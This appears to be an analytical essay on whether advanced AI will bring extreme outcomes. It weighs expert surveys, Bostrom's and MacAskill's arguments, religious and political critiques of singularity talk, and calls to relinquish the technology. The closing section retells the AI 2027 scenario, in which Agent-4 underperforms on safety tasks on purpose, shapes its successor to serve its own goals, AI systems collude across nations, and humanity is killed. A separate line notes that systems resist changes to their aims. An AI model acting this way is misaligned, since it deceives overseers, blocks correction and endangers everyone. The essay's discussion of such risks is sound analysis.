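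Now suppose that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so that the AI maximises 51 ln *x* + 49 ln *y*. It does best when the last unit is worth the same in either use. Then 51/*x* = 49/*y*, so *y* = 0.49*R* and people get 49 percent. If the AI gave people a weight of only 1 percent, they would still get 1 percent of everything it could reach, which might be far more than humanity has today.

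Partial alignment can give partly good results, but this depends on how the machine weighs its aims against each other as well as what those aims are. This matters because training may give a system some concern for people without making that concern its strongest motive. Even a generous share of resources would help people only if the AI understood what they need, since spending more on heroin, for example, would not help them.

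Jan Leike, when he led AI safety work at OpenAI, told a writer for Scientific American that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that solutions are either good enough or not. He said that how good they must be depends on how the technology develops. This view is more hopeful than a demand for perfection, but it still allows for extreme outcomes, because a system just below the threshold could behave very differently from one just above it.

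The calculation also assumes that a single AI divides everything. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubts that one project could improve its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world, because intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks and "there's no one place to improve it." If many systems had similar power, no one system's mistaken aims would decide everything. The systems might check one another and leave people with a reasonable share, but they might also make agreements that leave people out, so a moderate outcome isn't guaranteed.

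### End states that hold themselves in place

Even if AI at first brings a mix of some cures, some disasters and many disputes, that mix may not last. Bostrom's 2009 paper provides most of what is needed to argue that the future will eventually settle into one of a few permanent states.

Bostrom thinks it is implausible that human life will stay roughly as it is, because that would mean people had recently reached their final condition just when things seem to be changing faster than ever. He wrote that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half-century, the world would be almost fifty times richer by 2100.

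Some other states would be much harder to leave, and extinction would be permanent. Bostrom also describes a "singleton", a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. In the past, a country that stopped growth eventually faced rivals strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no rivals, and new methods of surveillance and law enforcement might protect it from revolt.

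Even a small chance of a permanent outcome each decade could make anything in between unlikely in the long run. Suppose that every decade brings a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 2 percent chance of a permanent singleton, and that otherwise things carry on. The chance that neither has happened after *n* decades is 0.97 to the power *n*, which is about 74 percent after a century and about 5 percent after a thousand years. Eventually one of them happens, with extinction in a third of cases and a singleton in two thirds.

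Bostrom doesn't go this far in the paper. He concludes only that this century's choices could conceivably have extensive consequences. The calculation works only if the chances don't shrink too quickly, and they might. If the combined chance is 10 percent in the first decade and halves every decade after that, there is about an 81 percent chance that neither event ever happens. Even if the argument holds, the extreme outcome may be many centuries away, and people may reach it slowly, without a takeoff.

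The more serious problem is that a permanent outcome need not be extreme. A singleton could keep a fairly pleasant and rather unjust world going for a million years. This might still be called an existential catastrophe, since the term covers more than extinction. But then the claim that the outcome will be extreme is true partly by definition, because the bad extreme includes worlds whose inhabitants are mostly content.

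### Protection from other dangers

The arguments about aims and end states mostly make the bad outcome worse. Another argument, that a superintelligence could protect people from pandemics, wars and other disasters, makes the good outcome better. An excellent future would then also be likely to last, whereas without that protection an engineered virus might end it.

How much this is worth depends on how much danger there would be without superintelligence. Among the estimates Bostrom collected, the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 percent chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees thought the odds of surviving this century were no better than even. Bostrom himself thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster this century below 25 percent. He warned that such estimates may be skewed, because people who think the threats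 are severe are more likely to write books about them. His own list of threats also includes superintelligent machines, so the whole 25 percent can't be counted as danger that a superintelligence would remove.

The protector might be dangerous too. To keep anyone from making a deadly virus, it would have to be able to detect and stop attempts anywhere. Much the same powers would make a bad singleton impossible to remove.

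### Surviving and falling short

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a world that avoids catastrophe may still achieve only a small part of what it could have. People who worry about extinction sometimes talk as if everything would go well once humanity survived, which he disputes.

He compares the two problems by multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the future if we survive, measured as a fraction of the best achievable future. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent and the future would then be 10 percent as good as possible. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it by 0.02, to 0.10, while making the future as good as possible would raise it by 0.72, to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large. The figures are illustrative, and the factor of 36 depends on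 them.

One reason to expect the future to achieve only a small fraction of its possible value is that people may need to get several things right at once to come close to the best outcome, such as whose welfare counts and how to divide resources. If these factors multiply, a civilisation that got halfway on each of five would achieve a thirty-second of the possible value, or about 3 percent. Many slave owners would have willingly included slavery in their idea of utopia, and we may have similar blind spots.

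On this view, there is a wide range of outcomes between extinction and utopia, and most futures in which humanity survives may fall there. But whether an outcome counts as in between depends heavily on the scale. A world without poverty or disease would be astonishingly good by any standard people have used so far, even if it reached only a tenth of what was possible. The scale matters for bad outcomes too. In Shapira's *AI Dystopia Is Just 8 Years Away*, the writer Robert Wright says that things could go horribly without extinction, such as something worse than the Second World War. On a scale from extinction to the best achievable future, even that might count as in between if humanity recovered.

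### What researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked respondents to divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as human extinction. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

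Another question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported the result as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which leaves out disempowerment.

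AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10 percent of the people invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The median estimate had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean had risen to 18.3 percent. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more.

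On average, respondents left about 82 percent for everything else, including extremely good outcomes as well as mild and neutral ones. This question doesn't show how much of that they gave to the mild and neutral ones.

In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI's long-term effect on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 percent expected a very good or fairly good effect, 19.4 percent a somewhat bad one and 9.7 percent an extremely bad one. The other 22.4 percent chose none of these.

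| Expected long-term effect | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very good or fairly good | 48.5% |
| Somewhat bad | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad | 9.7% |
| Any other answer | 22.4% |

Even if everyone in the top row meant "very good", the two extremes would total only 58 percent. If half of them did, the total would be about 34 percent. The poll is small, and it records only people's best guesses, so someone who answers "fairly good" may still think extinction quite possible. But the results give little support to the idea that intermediate outcomes are very unlikely.

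Other forecasts also give moderate outcomes substantial probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on a 2025 panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a huge change but well short of a singularity. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a study in which 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts gave a 2.1 percent chance to an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, and 0.38 percent to extinction by the end of the century. If both figures cover the same period, they thought such a catastrophe was more than four times as likely to stop short of extinction as to reach it.

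The 272 experts on the risk panel gave more alarming answers, judging 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to become catastrophic by 2030 if nothing changed. But the panel's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and humanity has recovered from much worse.

All these numbers are uncertain. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The AI Impacts researchers also think that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The answers predate AI's achievements in 2025 and 2026. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and in her book she argues that they differ so widely because "we are clueless".

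### Irving's even odds

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate in October 2026. He wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that he saw about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI.

Irving's 50 percent figure divides the probability evenly between two extremes, everyone dying and everyone not dying from this cause, so it isn't a moderate forecast. He also says it isn't precise. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* quotes his explanation that some years ago he settled on a range of 10 to 90 percent but didn't feel able to pick a point within it. He later decided that the honest solution was to take the middle. The figure therefore mostly reflects how many basic disagreements about AI remain open, and he doesn't expect them to be resolved until it is too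 late to change course.

Other people have given similar numbers, but often for different questions. Christiano's "coin flip" is his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes they will do better. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that this assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

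Irving's estimate supports only the catastrophic side of the claim that the outcome will be extreme. The other 50 percent could include a utopia, one of MacAskill's disappointing futures or something like the present with better medicine. Irving does think that "our actions over the next two to 10 years" will determine whether we survive, but those are the actions of a great many people, and together they may be decisive even if no single one is.

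## Do the story's religious form and political uses count against it?

Some critics of the singularity object to the story as a whole rather than to any particular step in the arguments about goals or self-improvement. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on public debate about risk, quotes a Washington Post article in which critics thought claims about AI and extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". Others think the story mostly serves the companies that tell it. Both complaints could be accurate without making any outcome less likely, but they are relevant to how much to trust the people who predict one.

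### New worlds and new bodies

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made the most detailed comparison. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) describes ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, as beginning with alienation, because evil makes good people suffer in the present world. In these texts, God will soon defeat evil and establish a perfect new kingdom. People tainted by sin couldn't live there as they are, so they will receive glorified, angelic bodies.

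Geraci finds the same elements in the popular science books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. People are alienated from their own bodies, which make them learn slowly, forget quickly and die. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. The new world consists of computation. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec expected machines to spread across the universe and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought", and Kurzweil expected dumb matter to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". People would get new bodies by uploading their minds, copying them from brains into machines. The uploaded minds would live in robots at first and later do without them because, as Kurzweil wrote in 1999, in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Both men also expected simulations good enough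 to bring back the dead.

The timetable matches as well. In Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, the parallel is with the thousand-year reign of Jesus on Earth, which comes before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. Moravec and Kurzweil similarly expect technology to produce an earthly paradise first and to replace biological life later. (The symposium grew out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, England, on a lawn that a small religious society had believed to be part of the Garden of Eden.)

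The story's resemblance to religious ones doesn't prove that it came from them. Anyone who dislikes dying and imagines unlimited power to change things will probably wish for a better body and a better place to live, whether or not they have read Revelation. Geraci's best evidence that religion influenced the story is a contrast with Japan. When the first industrial robots arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed ceremonies for them and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci thinks these traditions, in which ordinary objects can be sacred, helped people to welcome robots into the world they already had. The two cultures differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

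Geraci doesn't conclude that the forecasts are false. He says they matter "whether or not they are plausible", because popular books influence how people think about robots and why governments and companies pay for them. He wants the religious claims in those books made explicit so that people can argue about them.

### What people have to do

Millennialism is the expectation that a perfect world will replace the present one. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), James Hughes sorts its varieties by what they require people to do. Hughes runs a think tank sympathetic to using technology to overcome human limitations, and his paper appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008).

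Premillennialists believe everything will get much worse until Christ returns and puts it right. They think nothing people do can change when this happens or how it ends, so the most a believer can do is save souls in the meantime. Amillennialists believe the millennium has already begun, for example through the work of the Church. Postmillennialists believe people have to bring the millennium about, and this belief inspired campaigners against slavery and alcohol as well as would-be theocrats.

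It isn't obvious whether belief in the singularity is premillennial or postmillennial. According to Hughes, most believers think wars, bans and incompetence are unlikely to stop technological progress, which sounds premillennial. But CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* suggests that the optimistic view is a kind of postmillennialism, since people create the golden age themselves. Kurzweil could fit either, because in his account human engineers do the early work but there's little chance they won't.

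A common reply to the comparison is that the ending of a religious apocalypse is promised, while writers on the singularity make the ending depend on what people do. This answers the comparison with premillennialism, but not quite the one with postmillennialism, where human effort also matters. The better reply is that failure has different consequences. In the postmillennial beliefs Hughes describes, failure mostly means delay. In Leninism, his secular example, the working class may wander for centuries without the right leaders, but history is still more or less certain to reach its destination. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who fail to prevent an unaligned superintelligence won't get another chance.

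Their forecast is also unusual because nothing good follows the disaster. Hughes notes that very few religious movements have foretold an end without redemption. Even in Ragnarok, the Norse myth in which gods and humans are defeated, a new earth appears and a few survivors live on it in peace. Predictions of an end without renewal became popular only in more secular times, especially since the invention of nuclear weapons. So the bleakest version of the singularity looks less like a traditional apocalypse than the cheerful version does.

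*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) nevertheless fits both versions into one plot with six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the trials, and the rescuer is the researcher who solves the alignment problem. Thelot says the catastrophe is both inevitable and necessary for paradise. But the plot works only because Thelot combines one group's fears with another group's hopes. People who warn about extinction generally want to avoid the catastrophe altogether, and they don't think utopia requires one.

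Thelot's rescuer is still worth taking seriously because the role closely resembles the single-decision claim. In Thelot's telling, salvation depends on "whether a few technologists can successfully align this godlike machine". Hughes would see this as a possible case of the messianic error, the conviction that particular people, groups or projects have a unique part to play in bringing about the good ending. It is one of four mistakes that he thinks millennial thinking encourages. The others are excessive optimism, excessive pessimism and the fatalist belief that nothing anyone does will matter.

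Hughes thinks all four errors lead people to underestimate ordinary politics. Fatalists see no use in it, and messianists want the public to approve of the mission more than to support a policy. People who believe one project will save everybody can also come to see its opponents as enemies of humanity, because anyone who obstructs it puts everybody in danger. Hughes expected violence when people cast particular scientists or companies as such enemies, as the Unabomber did.

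But he also accepts that some individuals do have a unique role in history, so the form of a belief isn't enough to discredit it. He recommends asking whether the person holding it has considered alternatives. If someone says that one laboratory's choice will settle the future, the obvious alternatives are that another laboratory would make the same choice a few months later, or that a government would reverse it.

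### Which writers fit the pattern

Moravec and Kurzweil fit Geraci's pattern best, and Kurzweil doesn't seem to mind. He has called the work a "spiritual quest", and *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke photograph of him holding a street prophet's sign. The futurist John Smart welcomes the comparison. He often likens his own forecast, in which people and machines form a global mind, to the writings of the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected humanity to reach an "Omega Point" of union with God. The teenage Yudkowsky, who wanted a superintelligence to work out the meaning of life, also fits the pattern.

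Other writers fit the religious form only in part. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains instead of leaving their bodies behind. Vinge described a new world and new bodies, but unlike a prophet of paradise, he couldn't say whether they would be good. Joy feared an apocalypse but thought people could decline to develop the technologies that would cause it.

Christiano and Irving hardly fit the religious pattern. They promise no new world. Unlike most prophets, they give their warnings as rough probabilities, such as about 50 percent, and they expect to revise them.

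### What a belief's origin can show

Even if a forecast fit the religious pattern perfectly, that wouldn't show it was wrong. In the late 1990s some Christians took the Y2K bug as a sign of the End Times, while survivalists bought guns and generators. But the bug existed because old software stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900, and programmers still had to read the code to find out what would break. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. People still disagree about how much of that spending was necessary, and the fact that some of the worriers were religious doesn't settle the question.

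A belief's origins matter more when the main reason to hold it is that somebody else does. If a person would have predicted paradise whatever the evidence was, the prediction is a poor guide to the future. Hughes reports an observation by the technology writer Kevin Kelly that most people who predict an escape from death into machines expect it within their own lifetimes. Wishful thinking would produce the same pattern, so such dates deserve little weight. But this isn't a reason to reject Kurzweil's data on computer chips, which anybody can check, or Good's argument that a better designer would design better machines.

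Thelot goes further and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties. He cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. The list does show that people are too ready to make such predictions. But nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every prediction of that kind on the list would have failed even if some of the dangers had been serious. Most of the entries come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and a mistaken reading of scripture is weak evidence about forecasts based on experiments with machines.

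According to Geraci and Robinson's summary of her contribution, the anthropologist Beth Singler argues that anxiety underlies both hopes and fears about AI. This might help explain why the same people have so often moved between expecting rescue and expecting ruin. But anxiety is sometimes the right response. Hughes, for example, considers the fear people felt during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 entirely warranted.

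Singler and Watts (2024) give another reason for the religious comparison in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*: machines with human-level general intelligence always seem to be in the future. A belief does deserve suspicion when its believers keep postponing the test. But this objection has become weaker since 2024. AI agents now do some research tasks without help, so the belief is being tested at least in part.

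### Who gains from the story

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses more on how people use the story than on where it came from. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, he calls the prophecy "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of extinction while racing to build the machines present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge investment and very little interference. Their claim that the machines are inevitable, he says, makes it seem pointless to ask whether anyone should build them.

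His main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them all. Altman returned and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit."

The episode is good evidence that money can defeat a board set up to restrain a company, but much weaker evidence that the danger is imaginary. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone should be more alarmed to see that a company's owners and staff can override the people meant to stop it.

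In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres criticise the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. They trace the values behind this effort to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that the movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI. They say these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism (DAIR, *TESCREAL*).

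If eugenic attitudes have carried over, they could affect whose welfare a machine's designers take into account, which would matter a great deal for how good the future was. But knowing that someone belongs to the bundle tells you little about what they want done. Yudkowsky was a singularitarian when he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and he is still a leading rationalist now that he wants nobody to build it. Globaia, in a simplified guide to the paper, also cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views it describes. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for well-defined tasks, because developers can work out safety procedures for those. This advice is sensible whether or not one accepts their account of where the ideologies came from.

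### What the executives wrote

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examined what powerful people in AI have published. He began with 19 executives and investors and found 32 substantial texts by them since 2017. He then chose two texts by each of the seven who had written most on the subject, including Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

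He wanted to measure excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled sentences by whether they expressed or contradicted this trust and by how they dealt with concerns about AI. Then he counted the labels per thousand words, gave the more important ones double weight, and subtracted the total against from the total in favour. For example, if a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress, that is three per thousand words, which adds 6 to the score after doubling.

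Ten of the 14 texts both promised a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks, and each then managed, justified or resolved the concern in technology's favour. The exception, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged none. Five of the seven authors became more favourable to technology between their earlier and later texts. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft was the only one whose score fell after the launch of ChatGPT.

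The scoring makes some of this hard to interpret. Admitting a risk subtracts one point, but proposing a technical solution adds two. An engineer who wrote that cars crash and therefore need seat belts would score one point higher for devotion to technology than someone who never mentioned crashes. Pérez-Urbina calls the scores rough guides for closer reading, and his close readings are more persuasive than the numbers. The sample is also small. It excludes speeches and interviews, contains nothing by Elon Musk or Demis Hassabis, who had published no eligible texts, and ends before Amodei's long essay of January 2026 on the dangers of AI.

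These results support O'Sullivan's complaint about inevitability much better than his complaint about extinction. If warnings of catastrophe were the executives' main route to power, one would expect them to give the warnings more room as the money and the stakes grew. In these texts they mostly moved the other way. Pérez-Urbina also notes that 18 of the 19 did not sign the open letter of March 2023 that asked developers to pause work on the most powerful systems. (He takes this as a sign of disagreement, though people leave letters unsigned for all sorts of reasons.)

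Many warnings have come from people with little to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, resigned from Google in 2023 to warn about long-term risks. Joy was arguing against the interests of his own industry, and nobody read out I. J. Good's late note about extinction. Other people who warn do have something at stake, including book sales, donations and reputations, but so do some of the people who offer reassurance. Andreessen, who found nothing to worry about, invests in AI companies.

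O'Sullivan's own proposals also complicate his case. Along with audits of workplace software and citizens' assemblies, he suggests that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, and that countries should agree on limits to the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction are also asking for these safety requirements and research limits.

### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

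O'Sullivan's most testable charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and software that tracks warehouse workers' every movement. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June.

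One group of participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

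The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. When they repeated the test in the third experiment, with its larger sample, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and well within the range of chance. Their figures imply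 a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a real fall of 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with that result.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and use it all on extinction. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have fixed budgets and limited time. O'Sullivan points out that Britain's AI taskforce concentrated on extreme risks, and that the strictest duties in President Biden's executive order on AI applied to large future models. Headline experiments can't show whether officials would otherwise have spent that effort on warehouse workers. But the order is a poor example of lasting influence, because by the time O'Sullivan's essay appeared, President Trump's administration had replaced it with a directive on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which neither group of critics had wanted.

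Hoes and Gilardi's article is mainly about distraction and doesn't report how the utopian and catastrophic headlines compared in changing people's minds. A newer study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), compares catastrophe with more ordinary harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think extinction works badly as a message because people avoid thinking about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to get involved in AI policy, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages work. If they're right, talking about extinction is a poor way to win over the public, although O'Sullivan could reply that investors and ministers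 are the audience that counts.

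## Which decision is supposed to settle the matter?

People who expect one decision to settle how the singularity turns out disagree about which decision it is. Some mean whether to build superintelligent machines at all. Others mean what aims to give the first one, whether the leading developer races on or slows down, or what that developer does with its machine before anyone else has one. Different people would make these decisions at different times, and some arise only if an earlier one has gone a particular way.

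### Whether to build the machines

Bill Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies before building them, by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He called this relinquishment, and he reached it partly by ruling out the alternatives. Moving to other planets would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Shields against each technology seemed no better. Drexler had imagined an immune system for the living world, made of microscopic machines, but Joy objected that it might attack the living world itself, as a real immune system sometimes attacks the body.

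Joy wanted humanity as a whole to decide soon, because he thought "the last chance to assert control" was approaching fast. He expected it to be the last because nobody can take back an idea once it is out, and because people might get no warning. The last step towards a machine that copies itself might be small and sudden, unlike the last step towards the atomic bomb, which was large and difficult.

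His model was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to give up biological weapons. Such weapons would take enormous effort to invent, but other countries and terrorists could then copy them easily, leaving the inventor less safe. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The United States gave up these weapons out of self-interest, but its decision did not settle the matter. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for about two decades.

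Relinquishment would also take many decisions. Joy expected that inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, and that companies would resist giving up their secrets. Scientists and engineers would have to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if reporting them meant great personal sacrifice. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply by a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, calls the policy "obviously unrealistic".

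Joy's choice is permanent only if people build a self-copying machine that they can't control. If they decide not to build one, they can change their minds the following year, and so can their grandchildren, so relinquishment lasts only as long as people keep choosing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence. This is narrower than Joy's proposal, which would have limited genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the ban to cover everyone. If a superintelligence built anywhere with today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, a treaty that left out one capable country would not protect even the countries that signed it. Governments would also have to agree before anyone built one, because Yudkowsky and Soares think there is only one try.

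They don't want the ban to be permanent. It would prevent the catastrophe while it lasted, but leave the utopian half of the question open. Somebody would later have to decide when it was safe to lift the ban.

In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis expects people to fight over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines that he expects to have at least a trillion trillion times the capacity of a human brain. He wrote the paper in 2008, while directing a project in China to build an artificial brain. He predicts that one group, the Cosmists, will want to build artilects as a kind of scientific religion. Another group, the Terrans, will oppose building them because artilects might come to see people as pests. A third group, the Cyborgs, will want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains, which Terrans will see as no different from building artilects.

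In de Garis's account, the choice becomes final once the machines are too powerful to fight. The Terrans will see that moment coming and conclude that they must kill the Cosmists first. The Cosmists will have read the same arguments and armed themselves. He predicts a war late this century that will kill billions.

De Garis estimates the number of deaths by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars, with 1 million dead, the First World War, with 20 million, and the Second, with 50 to 100 million. The curve rests on only three points and leaves out the decades since 1945, in which no war has come close to the last figure. His evidence of a bitter division comes from asking audiences at his talks to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. The result usually falls between 60/40 and 40/60. But he also noticed that most people, himself included, were torn. Undecided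 people would also split roughly in half, and they don't usually start wars over the question that divides them.

It isn't clear that anyone in this story can choose whether to build artilects. One Cosmist argument is that building them will be "inevitable, because we will choose to do it". In another essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis writes that their rise is probably inevitable and that he sees "no way out" of the war. Whether to build them may be, as he says, the most important question of the century, but if their rise is inevitable, nobody can prevent it by deciding against it.

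### What the machine will aim at

In 1959 I. J. Good advised giving the machines the aim of serving human beings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also thinks much depends on the machines' aims. In September 2025 he asked Rodriguez to imagine a world with between one and five leading companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest systems. About ten minds would then decide almost everything, including what robot armies did and what information people saw, so whoever chose their values would in effect choose the future.

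The choice of a superintelligence's values would be hard to reverse, because a system with almost any aim has a reason to stop people from changing it, and a superintelligence could probably succeed. But Kokotajlo asked who gets to decide what the values are and answered "right now, nobody", because nobody knows how to put chosen values into such a system.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times columnist Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that programmers cannot write an AI's goal in a line of code. Developers reward some kinds of behaviour in training, and the AI's goals develop from whatever earned the reward. Kokotajlo compares the result to a call-centre worker who seems to want to solve your problem but may care more about whatever affects their pay. So in practice the "decision" about an AI's goals consists of thousands of smaller decisions about which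 tasks to train on and how to score the answers. Most of the people making them are probably thinking about something else, such as whether the product works.

If researchers learned to set an AI's goals reliably, there would be a real choice to make, and people would argue about who should make it. Kokotajlo thinks it would fall by default to the chief executive of the company that built the system. He expects the White House to insist on a role before then, producing something like an oligarchy. He would prefer an arrangement like the American army's, with a strict chain of command that answers to elected politicians. Setting that up would take another decision, or more likely a long series of them, and Congress would need to start well before the AI was ready.

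### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, specifies a date and a vote count for the choice between racing and slowing down. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems do its research. By September 2027 the company is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each of which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly fifty times as fast. Agent-4 has developed goals that its makers didn't intend. An older system, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its capacity to do those tasks badly. The company's safety researchers learn of this and other warning signs and write a memo about them.

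In October somebody leaks the memo to the New York Times. The government responds by forming an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the worried researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

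The story splits here. In one version the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Only two of the ten members would have to switch sides to change the result.

If the committee votes to continue, quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives politicians and generals such good advice that they hand over more and more decisions to it. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace treaty whose real purpose is to put a joint successor in charge of both countries. For a while people live in something close to utopia, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In mid-2030 the joint successor finds that people are in its way and kills them.

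If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. The company goes back to a weaker design that reasons in readable English and gradually builds from there to a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, so the American one can secure its cooperation by offering it a share of the resources in space. The public gets access to superhuman AI, the economy booms, and people begin to settle other worlds.

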